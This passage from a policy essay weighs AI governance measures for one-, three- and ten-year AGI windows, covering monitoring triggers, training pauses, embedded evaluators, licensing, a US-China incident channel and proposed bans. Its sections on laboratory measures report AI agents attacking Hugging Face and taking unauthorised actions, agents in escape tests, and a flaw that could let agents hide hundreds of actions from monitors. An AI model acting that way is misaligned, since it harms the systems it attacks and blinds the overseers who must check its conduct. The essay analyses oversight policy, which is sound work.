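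The Chinese case also helps answer this objection, because the regulator issued new rules less than a year later. An early rule that officials can replace in months does limited harm, and they learn something from it. An early treaty with the wrong definitions would be much worse, since every party would have to agree to change it. Governments are also in less of a hurry than the objection suggests. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* observes that most states worry more about regulating AI too much than too little. This makes sense for a small country that has to accept rules made elsewhere, but nobody will write the rules if every country reasons this way.

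Haste can also concentrate power, both in the few companies that could meet strict licensing rules and in governments that keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. Parson accepts that his proposal to give technical experts more authority to act on weak evidence raises serious questions of accountability. Legislators can reduce this danger by setting an end date for emergency powers and letting courts review their use. Acting slowly is also risky, because fast AI progress concentrates power too. One Forethought author guesses that the risk of a coup in a United States made dominant by AI would be about 22% if AI research were automated in 2027, but 10% if that happened in 2035.

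The most worrying objection is that urgency can justify a race. A government that believes AGI is three years away might conclude that it must build AGI before its rivals do rather than negotiate with them. Warnings like Glenn's could then shorten the window. Ord replies that racing is a poor strategy even for the leader. If the United States were about to gain a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong incentive to strike first. This argument might not persuade a government that thinks it can keep its lead secret, or that expects its rival to race regardless. People who announce short deadlines can't prevent others from misusing them, but they can specify what has to happen by then, as Glenn does by asking for an agency and licences.

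### Triggers and reversible steps

A trigger is an observation that sets off an action, with both agreed in advance. Triggers let governments start the slow work now, such as drafting laws and hiring inspectors, while postponing the most costly restrictions until there is better evidence that they are needed. This partly answers Collingridge, because the rules can exist before anyone knows whether they should apply.

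In the invented example, suppose the legislature passes a law whose strict limits take effect three months after a warning triggers them. The limits then come in time if the warning appears at least three months before the window closes, instead of the two and a half years needed without the law. But passing the law still takes more than two years, so it doesn't help if the window closes in one year.

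A government can also set triggers for both faster and slower progress. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* lists observations that should move forecasts earlier or later. One sign of faster progress would be a model completing a software project lasting several weeks, in code it hasn't seen before, with people correcting fewer than 5% of its steps. OpenAI's agents are probably some way from this, judging by their results on real research tasks. One sign of slower progress would be agents at several laboratories failing to improve at real work for a year. A government could tighten its rules after the first sign and relax them after the second.

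Most alarms may be false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous system appears this year, that the trigger has an 80% chance of detecting it, and that the trigger goes off by mistake in 10% of years without such a system. The chance of a real alarm is then 4% and the chance of a false one is 9.5%, so only about 30% of alarms are real. A 30% chance of a dangerous system is enough to justify stopping work for three months while inspectors look, but it may not justify a permanent ban. The first action should therefore be reversible. When biologists began combining DNA from different organisms in the 1970s, they halted some experiments while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under stricter laboratory rules, as Parson describes.

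Stopping AI development may be harder to undo. Companies could keep buying chips during a halt and then advance very quickly when it ended. Ord recognises this danger and suggests restricting the machines that make advanced chips if it becomes a problem. He also prefers a moratorium to a pause, because a pause implies that work restarts automatically, whereas a moratorium continues until society sees a compelling case for lifting it. That makes a moratorium the better choice if restarting too soon could be fatal, but a pause is better if the main worry is a false alarm.

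Triggers fail if the warning comes too late or nobody sees it. Ord argues that if AI made five years' worth of progress in one year, society might never see the smaller accidents that usually lead to regulation. Relying only on a serious accident as the trigger is therefore risky. A trigger that also responds to the pace of progress inside laboratories would be safer, but it requires outsiders to have regular access to the companies' data.

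Governments may also ignore a trigger when responding would be expensive. One remedy is to make the response automatic unless the legislature votes to stop it. Companies would then have to persuade legislators that the trigger was a false alarm, rather than just persuade them to do nothing.

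## What governments and laboratories can do in one, three or ten years

A company can adopt a trigger for pausing work without waiting for a legislature, and OpenAI did so in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it began monitoring much more of what its models do with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that software monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine what the agent has done. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

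The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses, which is a moderate increase for a measure that a laboratory can set up in weeks. If Jurkovic is right that avoiding catastrophe may take a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months, only measures that need no new law are likely to take effect in time.

An obvious weakness of this trigger is that it responds only to what the monitors detect. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported that a pilot review had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.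 OpenAI also writes the rule, decides whether an alert is false and can change the rule when it likes.

### Within a year: pauses, evaluators and incident reports

The training pauses of 2026 were short. In August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

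OpenAI's September pause in training lasted eleven days, about 1% of a three-year window, so it added almost no time. It was useful because OpenAI had a specific job to do. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and then resumed training. A pause to solve alignment, which no company has tried, would have no natural end like the completion of those repairs.

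Anthropic's latest delay is longer, at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that the company has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

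Six weeks is about 12% of a one-year window and 4% of a three-year one, but one company's delay adds less than that if its rivals carry on. The Bulgarian site Actualno points out that Anthropic itself released two new frontier models in November. A joint slowdown would achieve more, and Anthropic asked laboratories in June to prepare for one, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

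Nothing obliges a company to keep a promise to pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that promise in a new version in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nine months later the company delayed a major training run anyway. Its written rules were a poor guide to its behaviour, though in this case it was more cautious than they suggested.

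Outside evaluators could at least tell the public whether a company is doing what it claims. In his September essay, Amodei compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. They would have roughly the same access as an employee, and would check safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this first, and OpenAI followed. METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities at OpenAI, which suggests that outsiders can discover things a company has missed.

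The main objection is that companies still control evaluators' access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the commitment but argues that laboratories are giving evaluators less than they promised, because even a well-meaning company has commercial secrets to protect. Evaluators also can't stop a model they find dangerous. They can tell the company and perhaps the public, but they depend on someone else to act.

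The US government has also asked for outside checks, but only voluntary ones. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new legal duties. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team test its controls, bring in an outside auditor and give the results to an independent board committee. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Kumari in *US AI accord*.

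A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her own firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would probably gain from stricter standards, but it is a good question. The accord's best feature is that it applies to laboratories that have promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI. It is one page long and sets no penalties, so its results will depend on how seriously those companies take it.

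Incident reporting is cheaper than any of these measures and slows companies down the least. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Such reports let the victims repair the damage and let other laboratories look for the same fault in their own systems. But a company that decides for itself what counts as an incident may leave out the most embarrassing ones, so evaluators need to be able to check voluntary reports.

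### Within three years: testing, licences and waiting periods

Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would make most of these voluntary steps compulsory for companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks when they begin training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
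- A government agency, or testers it approves, would test and audit the models. The authorities could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would get access close to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help improve its successor for 60 to 90 days, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's abilities. The authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model that didn't meet them.

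The waiting period is the most original part because it limits the feedback from AI to AI research. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait would allow six. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, which would allow 26. Frontier models come out far less often, so for now the 14 days mostly give researchers a chance to study a new model before it starts doing AI research.

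A 90-day wait before using a new model to improve its successor could slow companies down even at today's pace. If each generation takes six months to build and the wait adds its full length, three years would produce four generations instead of six. The real loss would be smaller, since staff could keep using the previous model during the wait. The wait would also be hard to enforce. For example, it is unclear whether a new model that fixes a bug in the training software has helped to improve its successor. An evaluator inside the company could judge such cases, but a regulator who saw only an annual report probably couldn't.

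In July, Hassabis made a milder proposal, under which developers would voluntarily give a standards body, funded mostly by the industry, up to 30 days to review their models before release. The review would later become mandatory. Trump had already ordered a voluntary government review of frontier models in June, also before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so a standards body could start quickly. But 30 days is rather short, given that METR spent 11 weeks on its study of Anthropic. A review before release also comes too late to catch a model that causes harm while the company is using it internally, which is why Amodei's first requirement matters.

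Glenn's licensing system would go further than either proposal by requiring permission in advance. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses aviation as its model for mandatory testing. Regulators can certify an aircraft because engineers know much about why aircraft fail. Until AI has comparable tests, a licence would have to rely on what inspectors can check now, such as security against theft, the quality of monitoring and whether the company can shut a model down. Such a licence would give much weaker assurance than an aircraft certificate, but it would still exclude a careless developer.

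Critics disagree about whether Amodei's law would do too little or give him too much influence. thezvi worries that companies could satisfy the requirement for risk reports without being honest about the risks. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's law and a separate policy of its own. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for profit is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning. The November proposal partly addresses his objection because it would give the authorities power to overrule Anthropic, but legislators still shouldn't let the company write the details.

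A federal AI law is more likely than it was in the summer, since Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. If a law had to wait for his successor, it would have about 11 months to take effect before a three-year window closed at the end of 2029. Congress could save time by drafting and debating the bill before the successor takes office. A law may come sooner if the administration changes its mind. Its new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until early February, to report on the risks and opportunities. States can also act first, and Amodei wants any federal law to leave them free to be stricter in most areas.

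### A deal between the United States and China

In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November, probably meaning the leaders' next meeting, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted about an hour. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't take major military actions autonomously. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, so the exchange happened only if the presidents' conversation counts. That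 conversation produced a principle but no way to check whether the two countries follow it.

The US-China incident channel could be more useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains that each government must first require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on when to notify each other. The White House accord is voluntary, so it doesn't require companies to report.

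The threshold could determine whether the channel is useful as an early warning. Triolo thinks a likely threshold is an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Most of what the laboratories' agents did in 2026 would have met Triolo's threshold if it had affected systems in the other country, but little of it would have met Chan's. The lower threshold would produce more false alarms, but it would also give the governments more practice using the channel before a real emergency.

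Within three years, the dialogue might move from warnings to shared safety tests, and then perhaps to limits on what either country builds. Such limits look unlikely now. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China objected. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Beijing also rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September as a "Cold War playbook". Beijing had some reason to object, since Amodei wants to slow AI down while keeping chips away from China. The presidents may meet again at the G20 in Miami this month.

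### Over ten years: Plan A and prohibition

The most detailed plan for a long slowdown is *AI 2040*, by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to stop building new models in 2029, when superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They then cap what AI can do through the 2030s while researchers work on alignment and control, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group calls this Plan A and stresses that it is a recommendation, not a forecast.

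The plan depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. About 98.5% of AI chips would be in audited sites, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, but the rest could still matter. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year until the end of 2029, it will be eight times today's, and the missing 1.5% will equal about an eighth of all the chips that exist now. Gathering and powering those chips unnoticed would be difficult, but perhaps not impossible for a state.

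Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks verification isn't the main obstacle. The United States and China would have to settle who keeps the lead, who sees whose research and who inspects sites with military links. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but those same terms would make the United States refuse. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. This objection is strong while American leaders believe they are well ahead, but it would be weaker if they came to fear their own systems more than China's.

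In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carried it out. Suppose the risk without Plan A is 50%, a figure invented for illustration. Adopting the plan would then lower the risk by 35 percentage points. After allowing for the chance that it is never adopted, the expected reduction is 1.75 to 7 points. That justifies a lot of diplomatic work, but not relying on Plan A alone.

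Some people want a ban instead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international halt until AI development could continue without catastrophic risk. Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and forbid the most dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications.

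The ban on research is needed because a limit on computing power gets weaker as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by two thirds a year, then in five years a training run at the limit will produce a model as capable as a run about 240 times larger would today. But a ban on research is harder to enforce than a limit on computing power, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find a few people working on new methods.

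A law against "AI too powerful for humans to control", as Casar describes it, also needs a test that officials can apply before anyone builds such a system. The test would probably have to use something measurable, such as computing power or performance at AI research, and it would sometimes misclassify systems.

Amodei calls even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi replies that this seems to be an objection to a pause that China doesn't join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. Amodei's answer would show how much of the dispute is about China. If he would oppose even that pause, he must think either that the benefits of AI can't wait or that companies can make it safe in time, and critics could examine those claims directly.

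### The case for not slowing down

Trump cites the US lead over China as a reason not to slow AI development. He told reporters in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI [superintelligence]", though he also said people must manage its bad elements carefully (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

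If his estimate is right, the United States has time for some caution. A six-week delay or a 30-day review would barely affect a one-year lead. But if 90-day waits reduced six generations of models to four over three years, American companies would make only two years' worth of progress in that time. That would erase the lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all. In the worst case, then, a strict American waiting period could last about three years before it needed a Chinese equivalent. That is a reason to act now and negotiate during those years.

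Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November, argued in Paris in 2025 that the way to make AI safe was to develop it in the open, where more people could examine it. Openness helps outsiders find faults, but a dangerous model that has been released openly can't be recalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat, and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can hold back alone, but not that it will when a rival is about to overtake it. Both men's businesses stood to lose money from a slowdown.

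The case for limiting the damage AI could do is stronger than the case for trying to control its pace. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, sets out five futures, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and recommends testing policies against all of them. Governments that do this don't have to guess when AGI will arrive. They can prepare hospitals to work without their computers, help power companies separate their control systems from the Internet and store protective equipment for a pandemic. These steps would help against criminals and natural disease even if AGI never arrived.

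AI can help with some of this work. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Programmers had fixed the underlying mistake in the source code in February without realising that it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI's warning. Each organisation that uses Brotli still has to install the update, which can take small hospitals and water companies months. In September Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the Internet. If he is right, installing updates is the part of the repair work that needs money now.

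Resilience helps people survive attacks and accidents, but it wouldn't give them back control over a system that could defeat all their defences. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can reasonably put nearly all of the effort into resilience, but anyone who puts the chance at even a few per cent should also want some way to slow AI development.

### Which measures fit which window

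The table assumes that work starts now. The first five measures are worth having however long the window is, but the value of the rest depends on its length.

| Measure | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and triggers inside laboratories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by law if possible | Yes, by law |
| Incident reporting | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by law if possible | Yes, by law |
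| Stronger defences for software and essential services | Yes, starting with the worst gaps | Yes | Yes |
| US–China warning channel | Yes, in a basic form | Yes | Yes, as a basis for limits |
| Voluntary pauses | Most valuable here | Useful if rivals join in | Hard to sustain |
| Mandatory testing and licensing | Too late | Yes, if drafting starts now | Yes |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a model improves its successor | Only if companies volunteer | Yes | Needs a Chinese equivalent |
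| Plan A | Too late | Barely in time | Yes, and the halt could come later |
| International ban on superintelligence | Only as an emergency halt | With weak verification | Possible if the major powers agree |
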